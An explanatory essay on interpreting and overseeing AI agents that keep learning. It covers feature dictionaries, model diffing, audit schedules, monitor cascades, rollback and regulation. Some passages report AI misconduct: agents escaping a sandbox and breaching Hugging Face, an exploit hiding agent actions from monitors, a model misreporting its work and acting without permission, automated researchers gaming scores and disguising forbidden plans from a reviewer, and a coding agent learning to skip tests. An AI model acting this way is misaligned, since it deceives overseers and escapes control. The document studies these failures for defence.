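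Suppose that x has only two numbers and that the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation (1, 1) almost exactly by using either the first two features at strength 1 each or the third alone at strength 1.41. The strengths add up to 2 for the pair, so the penalty is lower for the single feature. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could describe every activation as a mixture of thousands of features, which would be no easier to read than the original numbers.

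To work out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. The resulting dictionary is useful, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists several ways it can fail. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. One concept may split into several features or be absorbed into another feature. Training the dictionary again from a different random start can also produce different features.

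### An old dictionary and a new network

A dictionary describes the network whose activations it was fitted to. Suppose an engineer has labelled the direction (1, 0, 0) "slow tests", and the dictionary has no feature that uses the third number because the old network never used it. After an update, the network represents a new concept, "tests it can skip", along (0.6, 0, 0.8). The dictionary shows "slow tests" at a strength of about 0.6 and does not reconstruct (0, 0, 0.8), which is 64% of the squared length. The engineer sees a familiar label and may conclude that nothing has changed.

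She could get a warning from the reconstruction error. If it rises on the same inputs after an update, the new version is probably computing something that the dictionary doesn't cover. But she can't tell from the error what that is, and if the new concept matters for only one input in 1,000, the average error will hardly change.

Fitting a fresh dictionary to the new version may give the new concept its own feature. But the old and new dictionaries are hard to compare because they number and divide their features differently. Feature 4,000 in one doesn't correspond to feature 4,000 in the other. Model diffing tries to avoid this problem by examining both versions together.

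### Comparing two versions

The simplest way to find what a network has newly learned is to run the same prompts through the versions from before and after an update, subtract one set of activations from the other, and average the differences. This needs no dictionary. However, if the update raises an activation by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average difference is zero and the method misses the change.

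A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder shared by the old and new versions of the network. It gives each input one list of feature strengths, but each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding the old version's activations and one for rebuilding the new version's. If the direction for the old version has a length close to zero and the direction for the new version does not, only the new version uses that feature.

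Ordinary crosscoders often miss newly learned concepts because two versions of a model share nearly all their concepts, and the shared ones fill the dictionary. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this with a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model and the rest for what they share. The method can also compare models with different architectures. An operator would need this if she replaced an agent's model with one of a different design.

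*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves features in a similar way to find the effects of narrow fine-tuning. It was tested on ten models fine-tuned to behave in particular ways. A method succeeded on a model if it found a feature that fitted the behaviour and could be used to steer it. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, while three older crosscoders succeeded on six, five and four. The researchers knew what each model had learned, so they could recognise the right feature. Someone inspecting an agent that has trained on its own experience wouldn't have that advantage.

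A change may also be hard to describe as a list of features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that some reasoning habits coordinate several mechanisms over a long stretch of text. It instead proposes building the difference between two models out of parts that people understand, and measuring how much of the newer model's performance the construction recovers. A low score suggests that the newer model learned something the construction can't represent.

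### What reinforcement learning changed in a small model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked features through a whole training run. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths problems for 600 steps and saved a copy every 50 steps, giving them 13 versions including the original. The model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and enclosed in the required markup, such as an answer tag.

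They then trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from all 13 versions. It has 12,288 features and keeps only the 32 most active for each input, which replaces the sparsity penalty. Because the dictionary stays fixed, each feature means the same direction at every step, and its drift is the change in its average activity ā:

Δ = ā(step 600) − ā(step 0)

The activations changed gradually, and most of the change was in about ten features near the end of the network. Features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and new reasoning steps became more active. Features for a problem's subject matter and for connecting text became less active.

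To test whether the amplified features caused the improvement, Du and colleagues steered the original model by adding these features' directions to its activations while it ran.

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Used the wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

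Steering in random directions didn't produce the same improvement, and doubling the best steering strength reduced the accuracy to zero.

Du and colleagues conclude that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and that the training mainly drew out abilities the model already had. They don't show how they calculated the 80%. In their table, steering raises the rewarded measure by 14.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 12.5 from training. Most of the gain from training came from formatting. Correct answers in any format rose by only 3.3 points after training, which is well within the margin of error. In one example, the original model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the required wrapper around it, and the trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the wrapper. The steering experiment therefore shows that existing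 features can reproduce a change in formatting, which is much less surprising than reproducing a new skill.

Another experiment gives better evidence about skill. Du and colleagues collected 29 school-level problems that a related maths model got wrong before training and right afterwards. They let the original model try each problem 64 times. It succeeded on 23.5% of attempts and solved every problem at least once. Training made the model more likely to solve these problems, but it could already solve them sometimes, so an auditor who sampled the original model often enough could have seen correct solutions in advance. This may not hold for problems far beyond the original model's ability.

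Du and colleagues identified a small group of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them reduced its accuracy on school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features made almost no difference. Yet steering the original model by forcing the arithmetic features to be active recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points gained in training. These features stayed active while the trained model wrote out a solution, but faded in the original model. Training seems to have changed how long the network uses features it already had, which supports the objection that a list of features can miss a change in how they are coordinated.

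Du and colleagues also announce a synthetic test of whether reinforcement learning can create new features, using a task whose features they know because they built them. They do not report the test's design or any results, so the paper leaves the question open.

Their dictionary wouldn't reliably find new features either. It leaves a little over half of the variance in the activations unexplained. They also trained it on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could miss features that appear only during a solution. The method works only in retrospect, since the dictionary has to be trained on every version it compares. With a model that changes as often as Cursor's Composer, an operator would have to keep retraining the dictionary and reinterpreting its features.

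### Longer and more exploratory training

A run of 600 steps on problems with known answers gives a model little time or reason to develop new concepts. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the share of correct answers, counted in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that formatting can't explain. The improvement was modest, the model was small, and they did not establish whether new features were involved. Still, the result suggests that we shouldn't assume findings from short runs apply to long ones.

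Behavioural studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. In some, it only makes the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but in another, prolonged training lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. An open-ended agent would train for much longer than any of these models, and on tasks that its earlier successes had made possible, so it would have more opportunity to form concepts its original model lacked.

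Game-playing agents show that reinforcement learning can create concepts, at least when training starts from scratch. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from, so any chess concepts in its network came from that training.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They trained linear probes for many concepts, from the presence of a passed pawn to a full evaluation of the position, and applied the probes at every stage of the network and at many points in training.

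The probes could predict many concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from the board position it received as input, so the network must have been computing relevant information. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluations depended mainly on the value of the pieces on the board. King safety and mobility became important much later. Many concepts appeared at about the same time, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run followed a very similar course. However, AlphaZero's move preferences developed in a different order from those of human players over the history of chess.

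This was encouraging for interpretability because it showed that a system can learn recognisable concepts without human examples. But the probes could find only concepts that people had supplied, and they reconstructed those concepts incompletely. McGrath and colleagues also point out that their probes show correlation, not causation.

### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts that people had not supplied. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so each search contains a line of play that it preferred and others that it rejected. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains the preference and look for it as a direction v:

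minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ are the network's activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ are those of a rejected line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute sizes of v's entries, keeps the direction simple. As written, v = 0 meets the conditions, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides of the inequality. For concepts that AlphaZero plays to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

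Most directions found this way are familiar, or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them:

1. They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it learned late in training.
2. They tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions exemplifying the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
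3. They tested for novelty by trying to rebuild v from the network's activations on human games and on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass the last two filters.

Four grandmasters then each tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each person had only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, and together they solved 13 out of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 out of 52 afterwards.

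In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it directly. The advanced pawn weakened the black king's position enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles before studying it and two of four new ones afterwards. Another grandmaster, who studied a different concept, found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle beforehand but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards.

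The study had no control group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so practice or easier puzzles could explain some of the improvement. The ideas may also be less novel than the word "concept" suggests, since many combined familiar principles in ways that human players would normally reject. A journal published a peer-reviewed version of the study in 2025.

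The test of understanding may be more useful to people overseeing AI than the chess itself. A person has grasped a concept if she can apply it to new cases, and an auditor could judge an explanation of an agent's behaviour by the same standard. The filters are less suitable for auditing because they discard concepts that the student can't learn from examples, and a dangerous concept might be among them. The method also relies on AlphaZero's record of rejected lines. A language-model agent doesn't usually keep such a record, although an auditor could perhaps compare successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same task instead.

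### Planning inside a Sokoban agent

Training can also produce an ability that the designers did not build in. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent is model-free, meaning that it has no component designed to predict the consequences of its actions.

The researchers trained probes for concepts that a planner would need, then watched how plans formed in the agent's activations. When they changed the plans directly, the agent's behaviour changed too, so the plans helped determine what it did. During training, the agent began to plan at the same time as it began to do better with extra computing time. Its method resembled a search that works forward from the current position and backward from the goal in parallel.

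An engineer who knew only the agent's design would have had no reason to expect this. But the researchers already had a good idea of what a Sokoban plan would contain. They might have missed a plan made of concepts they hadn't thought of, just as McGrath and colleagues' probes could not have found the ideas that surprised the grandmasters.

### Automatic labels and the universal explainer

Even a good dictionary is of little use until someone works out what its features mean. If each of the 28 layers in Du and colleagues' model had a dictionary the size of theirs, there would be about 344,000 features in total. Labelling them at one minute each would take more than 5,700 hours, even though the model is tiny compared with commercial ones.

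Researchers therefore have language models write the labels. They show the model texts that strongly activate a feature and ask what the texts have in common. They can check the label by having another model use it to predict how active the feature will be on new texts. Naseem notes that such descriptions may be after-the-fact rationalisations and are difficult to validate. Labels based on the strongest examples can also miss changes in what a feature responds to. Suppose a feature at first responds only to tests that are irrelevant to a task, and after training also responds to relevant tests, but more weakly. Its strongest examples may stay the same, and so may its label. A labelling model may also describe an unfamiliar concept with the nearest familiar phrase.

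More generally, Hughes and colleagues argue that interpreting an open-ended system with current methods would take a formidable effort in every new domain the system enters. Automated interpretability might produce explanations that grow more complex as the system does, but the interpreter would then have to be able to explain whatever the system came up with. They call such an interpreter a universal explainer, a term borrowed from the physicist David Deutsch, and consider building one a sizeable challenge.

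Their objection is strongest against attempts to explain everything. A monitor often needs much less. It may only need to know, for example, that a new concept affects which tests the coding agent runs. But deciding which new concepts matter still requires some understanding of each, and the learnability condition doesn't guarantee that an interpreter learns as fast as the system changes. If the interpreter keeps learning to keep up, someone has to audit it as well.

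Hughes and colleagues suggest designing open-ended systems that are easier to interpret, or whose goal is to teach their observers. Schut and colleagues' study suggests a way to measure such teaching. A developer could reward a system when people correctly predict its behaviour in cases they haven't seen. Rewarding explanations for being convincing would be riskier, since the system might learn to be persuasive instead of accurate.

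### The words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use a method called the Jacobian lens, whose features come already labeled. It measures how a small change to a model's activations at one layer would change the scores of every possible next word, both immediately and later in the text. Averaging these effects over many texts shows which words a given activation makes the model more likely to say.

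For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, h_final,t′ is the final-layer activation at the same or a later position t′, and E is the average over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's own output step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because it picks out concepts that the model could talk about in many contexts, instead of those it happens to mention in one.

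The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, they included "halfway" and "done". In safety tests, they revealed strategic thoughts about leverage and manipulation that were absent from the model's outputs. The lists for a model trained to write malicious code included "secretly" and "trick". In some evaluations, the lists included "fake" and "fictional", and when researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed previously hidden malicious tendencies.

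The lens suits a model whose weights change, because an operator can recompute the matrices after an update without collecting labelled examples or naming features. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to compare a base model with its post-trained version. After post-training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading the user's message.

However, the lens misses most of the model's features. It identifies only a limited set of representations, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, though they describe extensions to longer phrases. Its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. According to Anthropic, most of what the model does doesn't involve the J-space. Blocking the J-space left Claude fluent but removed its more complex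 abilities.

An elaborate plan to deceive someone might therefore show up in the J-space, because the model would need to reason about it, but a routine habit might not. If a developer trained the coding agent's shortcut into its weights, skipping the network tests could become as automatic as correct grammar. A new concept that people have no word for is also a problem, because the lens can describe it only with words the model already has. These are inferences from how the method works, and Gurnee and colleagues did not study an agent that learns from months of experience.

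### How much remains unexplained

Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow. In an agent that learns from experience, it could widen even if the model stays the same size, whenever training changes the network faster than people can examine it.

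They also say it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the critical failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Their open problems include whether an interpretation describes something real in the network, and whether the methods work for designs other than transformers. Du and colleagues' results illustrate the first problem. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same activations and compared the directions of the most amplified features. The three kinds that keep few features active agreed with each other better than chance but far from perfectly, and their agreement with the two kinds that keep thousands active was close to chance. All five showed the same general pattern of more formatting and less content, so an auditor should probably trust such a pattern more than any single feature.

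Another risk on their list is false confidence from partial understanding. One safeguard is to turn each interpretation into a prediction that could fail. Suppose the developer had trained the shortcut into the coding agent's weights, and a crosscoder found a new feature that a language model labelled "tests that can be skipped". The engineer could suppress the feature and count how many network tests the agent runs on 50 login tasks. If the number didn't change, either the label is wrong or the habit doesn't depend on that feature alone.

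## Keeping oversight current as the agent changes

An engineer who suppresses a feature and counts the network tests learns about one version of the coding agent, and her company may be running another by the time she finishes. She can reset a probe's threshold or fit a new dictionary, but someone has to decide when she should, and what the agent may do until then.

### A weekly audit of an agent that changes daily

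Suppose a full audit of the coding agent takes seven days and the agent changes every night. An auditor copies version 0 and reports on it a week later, when developers are already using version 7. She immediately starts auditing version 7, but version 0 remains the newest audited version until she reports again on day 14. If she continues this way, the version in use is always 7 to 13 changes ahead of the newest audited version from the first report on.

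With seven audit teams, the company could start an audit and receive a report every day, but each audit would still take a week. To avoid running unaudited versions, the company has to hold each one back until an auditor has passed it, so developers wait longer for improvements.

| Arrangement | Changes since the last audited version | Age of the newest learning in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One team, agent keeps changing | 7 to 13 | current |
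| Seven teams, agent keeps changing | 7 | current |
| One team, only audited versions in use | 0 | 7 to 13 days |
| Seven teams, only audited versions in use | 0 | 7 days |

Alternatively, the company could run a quick check every night, order a full audit only when a change fails the check, and freeze the agent during the audit. If one change in 10 fails, the agent learns for 10 days on average and is then frozen for 7, so it is learning 59% of the time. That share rises to 81% if one change in 30 fails, and falls to 12.5% if every change leads to an audit.

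The quick check will miss some harmful changes, so the company would still want to run full audits on a regular schedule. If a full audit starts at least every 30 days, a harmful change that passed the quick check could stay in use for up to 37 days.

### Audits triggered by change

Developers' safety policies typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some also schedule evaluations by how much the model has changed. Under an early version of OpenAI's policy, as summarised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the company would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled.

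*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defends such a tight trigger. In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous ability might appear over a threefold increase or less. A developer that waited longer could miss it.

The coding agent would never set off this trigger, because writing a note, a script and a checklist takes no training compute. Its company could instead order an audit whenever the agent adds a tool or edits its checklist. That rule would have caught quick_test after the second task. Notes are harder to cover, because an agent may write one after every task. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also measured a gradual rise in violations that came from ordinary entries accumulating, so a trigger might have to measure how much the memory has grown since the last audit.

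A change in behaviour can also trigger an audit. The company could give the agent the same 50 login tasks every night and order an audit if the number of network tests falls by a tenth. This would work no matter how the agent acquired the habit, but only for behaviour that someone chose to count.

Hughes and colleagues want open-ended systems to bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to the user's attention. An agent that did this reliably would save auditors a lot of searching. But the coding agent had no evidence that quick_test was anything other than an improvement, so it would probably have reported a faster test run.

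### Limits on how much may change

In *Position*, Sheth and colleagues propose complexity or novelty budgets, which limit the rate or size of change from one artifact to the next. They also suggest keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe. They don't specify a unit for either limit, and they don't test either one.

Limiting how much an agent can change in each update isn't enough, because 30 permitted updates in the same direction can take it 30 times as far as one. The company can instead limit how far the agent moves from its last audited version. Once the agent reaches that limit, it can't move any further until people audit the new version. An accelerating system would reach the limit sooner and spend more of its time waiting for audits. Its learning could still be open-ended, but the pace would depend on how fast people can examine it.

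Choosing the budget's unit is harder. The coding agent's first note was eight words long, so it would use almost none of a budget that counted changed text. A budget for behaviour might limit how far the share of relevant tests can fall, but someone has to pick that measure in advance. Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge novelty and risk in domains that nobody can specify formally. The budget would then depend on the model's judgement, and the model, like any monitor, would have to recognise unfamiliar harm.

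Stricter budgets also do more to delay improvements. An agent that found a much better way to test software would have to introduce it in pieces or wait for an audit, even if the whole change was harmless.

### Cheap monitors in front of costly ones

Between audits, someone still has to watch what the agent does. Careful monitors are too expensive to run on everything, so companies run cheaper ones first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response.

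NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how cases are escalated. Activation probes screen the model's activity and are set to miss little, even if that means some false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs the events from the available transcripts and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

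The costlier layers never see what the first one lets through, so OpenAI also sends them a random 5% of the activity that the probes passed. Suppose the probes never react to quick_test. Each use of it then has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, and the chance that at least one of n uses does is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which reaches 95% at n = 59. Random sampling therefore suits learned habits, because they recur. It offers little protection against a single disastrous action, which would escape the sample 19 times out of 20. The reviewer also has to recognise the problem when it sees it.

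Traffic from frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. This takes more compute, but the review doesn't depend on probes that may be outdated because the model has changed. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and at each compaction. Checking at compaction is sensible because summaries lose many instructions.

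In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computation needed to run a model where it was applied (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Staff are also expected to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If an agent keeps inventing harmless new behaviour, this rule could often stop work.

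OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI built these safeguards after the incident, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch other kinds of failure. A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

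Anthropic and Google have built similar cascades. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* points out that both are meant to catch misuse by people, and that neither addresses whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade the probe. Such evasion may be the more important risk for an agent that trains on its own experience.

### Freezing a version and going back

After an alarm, a company can stop the agent from changing or restore an earlier version. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the new model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and pushed ahead without asking permission. Users kept the earlier model, which was possible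 because OpenAI had two distinct versions to compare and had not yet released the second.

Restoring an agent that has been learning in use is more complicated. The engineer has to restore its weights, memory, tools and workflow together, since an agent that keeps its old note can write the script again. She also loses everything useful the agent has learned since the saved version. Restoring the agent doesn't undo the emails it has sent, and other agents may have copied its skills.

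A restored agent may also relearn the same habit from the same experience. If she restores the coding agent to its state on the day before its first task, the test suite will still hang, and the agent may well write the same note. So she also has to remove the cause, by repairing the hanging tests or adding a rule about when the agent may skip them.

Freezing delays training even when it works. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Smaller runs let a company keep studying its models during a freeze, but they will not show behaviour that appears only at full scale.

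### Monitors that learn

The definition of open-endedness implies that an observer who keeps studying a system will predict it better than one who has stopped. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest oversight systems that learn alongside the agent, extend to new kinds of artifact and adjust their own thresholds. Such systems might be open-ended themselves. Sheth and colleagues present this as a research direction and describe no working example.

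A monitor that learns needs feedback on its verdicts, which people can supply only slowly. It could learn from its own plentiful earlier verdicts, but it would then reinforce its mistakes. Complaints and broken software provide more independent feedback, but this arrives late, and never arrives for faults that nobody notices.

A monitor that learns can also come to treat the agent's harmful habit as normal, as a refitted anomaly detector does. Comparing the agent with a fixed baseline instead of its own recent behaviour would prevent this.

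A fixed baseline keeps triggering false alarms after the agent drops obsolete tests. A person should probably decide when to update the baseline and record why. The record would at least show how far the baseline has shifted in a year.

When the agent and monitor drift together, they may agree more and more, so their agreement is not evidence of safety. The company needs a reference that neither of them influences. One candidate is a fixed set of old incidents with known answers, which would show whether an update has made the monitor get cases wrong that it used to get right. But this set can't show that the monitor detects new kinds of harm.

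New human-labelled cases would help with that, but serious harm is usually too rare for a random sample to contain enough of it. Testers therefore have to plant failures, and they will mostly plant ones they can imagine. Sheth and colleagues also want benchmarks that evolve with the system. Such benchmarks would cover more, but if the tests get harder, a score of 90% in June isn't comparable with 90% in January unless part of the benchmark stays the same.

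If the monitor's alarms also affect the agent's rewards, the agent may learn to hide from it. Hughes and colleagues warn that two systems, each open-ended on its own, can both stop being open-ended when they interact, which halts progress. An agent and its monitor could similarly settle into a stable routine where the monitor checks only for what the agent has already learned to avoid.

A monitor that learns from experience also changes, so an audit of it goes out of date too. Adding a second monitor to watch the first leaves the same problem unless people can test the whole arrangement from outside. In a pilot review of this kind, METR and Redwood Research discovered an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that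 it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Two precautions take few resources and seem worthwhile. An operator can run a frozen copy of the monitor alongside the learning one and send a person the cases where the two disagree. The operator can also update the monitor and the agent at different times, so that a sudden change in the number of alarms has one likely cause.

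### Automated auditing and repair

Many of the figures above would improve if an audit took hours instead of a week. In 2025, Anthropic used an auditing agent based on Claude to examine OpenAI's models in thousands of simulated interactions, many of them long and unusual. Anthropic was not acutely concerned about high-stakes sabotage by any of the models, partly because they had already been in use for some time. An agent that changed last night would not have that history of use.

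Auditing agents can also use a model's internals. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* discusses a technique that turns activations into plain-language explanations. These explanations contain invented details, but their general or recurring themes are more trustworthy. This makes them a good source of hypotheses, which an auditor can then check by other means.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents repair ten known failures in models, including deception, reward hacking and giving in to a user's false belief. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, received scores on three to five safety benchmarks and tried again.

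For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score after training − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as one half. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

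For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. It also did better in almost all the simulated multi-turn audits, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

The best automated methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Model usage costs about $4 an hour for each agent, so a full 48-hour search by five agents costs less than $1,000, not counting the graphics processors.

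In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. An agent that changes daily would have gone through two or three versions in that time.

The main limitation is that the study covered only well-characterised failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an automated researcher has nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may also appear only over days of work, so each attempt would take far longer than 30 minutes. The researchers also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which an agent that trains on its own work would undergo.

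A monitor also found cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 trajectories (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score from noise. In others, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 both confirmed the cheating and powered the researchers, so the monitor may have shared some of their blind spots.

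Open-ended search can look for failures that nobody has listed in detail. In Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024), a language model repeatedly varies a collection of attack prompts. The method sorts the prompts by kind of risk and style of attack, and keeps the most effective one in each category. People choose the categories, so the search finds new attacks more easily than new kinds of harm.

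OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own restricted environments before it resumed training in October 2026. The Straits Times reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. This is good evidence that such searches can surprise their operators. But an escape from a sandbox is easy to recognise, and a search for habits like skipping the network tests would need another way to tell when it had succeeded.

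### The case that learning makes agents safer

Silver and Sutton argue that if an agent doesn't learn, its behaviour may no longer suit its surroundings after a change such as broken hardware, a pandemic or a scientific discovery. An agent that learns can adapt to such changes, and it can also adapt when people are alarmed.

They apply the same reasoning to rewards. If a company rewards an agent for making paperclips, people's concern could lead the company to change the reward long before the agent uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system, and they accept that adjusting rewards this way doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

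Some of the evidence supports them. Claude's offline review in Pokémon Red found the false note about a building, and Cursor changed Composer's reward after noticing the broken tool calls. The first correction depended on a raw log that the mistaken note had not altered, and the second depended on people watching. An agent that kept only its own summaries, or one that nobody watched, would have had less chance of recovering.

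Hughes and colleagues make a related proposal for society as well as for single agents. They argue that if new safety problems are inevitable and unpredictable, people and AI should form a system that solves these problems as they arise and gets stronger from doing so. They call this anti-fragile safety. It requires ways to understand and monitor emerging risks and to coordinate a rapid response.

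OpenAI's history in 2026 partly fits the proposal. After the failures of its long-running model and the Hugging Face attack, it built new tests and monitors, then caught the September escape within minutes. These were different incidents, so comparing them can't show how much safer its systems became. The proposal also works only for failures that someone notices and that leave people able to respond.

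Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can make systems more robust, for example by generating varied attacks to train against, but argue that the same mechanisms can also produce failures that are harder to predict once a system moves beyond tested conditions. They are also not reassured by the view that groups of agents may develop cooperative behaviour without outside control, because coordinated agents are not necessarily safe and cooperation in a controlled setting may not last over a long, loosely constrained run. They call for safety analysis early enough to avoid both failures and a regulatory overreaction, rather than broad limits on open-ended research.

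Much of Silver and Sutton's case still holds despite this reply. A fixed agent can become unsafe as the world changes, so freezing it is not a permanent solution. The disagreement is mainly about whether corrective feedback will arrive in time, and that depends on the kind of harm.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act explicitly covers learning in systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and must pass another after a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), a change in a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

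This resembles a change budget that the provider declares beforehand. A provider might specify that a ranking system will adjust its weights every month within stated limits on its error rates. The rule fits an open-ended agent badly because nobody can describe its changes in advance. An unforeseen change counts as a substantial modification only if it also affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose, so the provider must be able to tell when it does.

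Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, partly to check that it still complies. Article 15 requires them to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and to mitigate any loops that remain. For example, if the ranking system undervalues applicants from one university, the employer hires fewer of them, and the system then has fewer successful examples to learn from.

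The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, gave companies more time to prepare by postponing the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company handles these rules, and applies to models it has released and to some internal uses that risk circumventing oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. This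 combines a fixed schedule with a change trigger, as the nightly check with a monthly backstop does.

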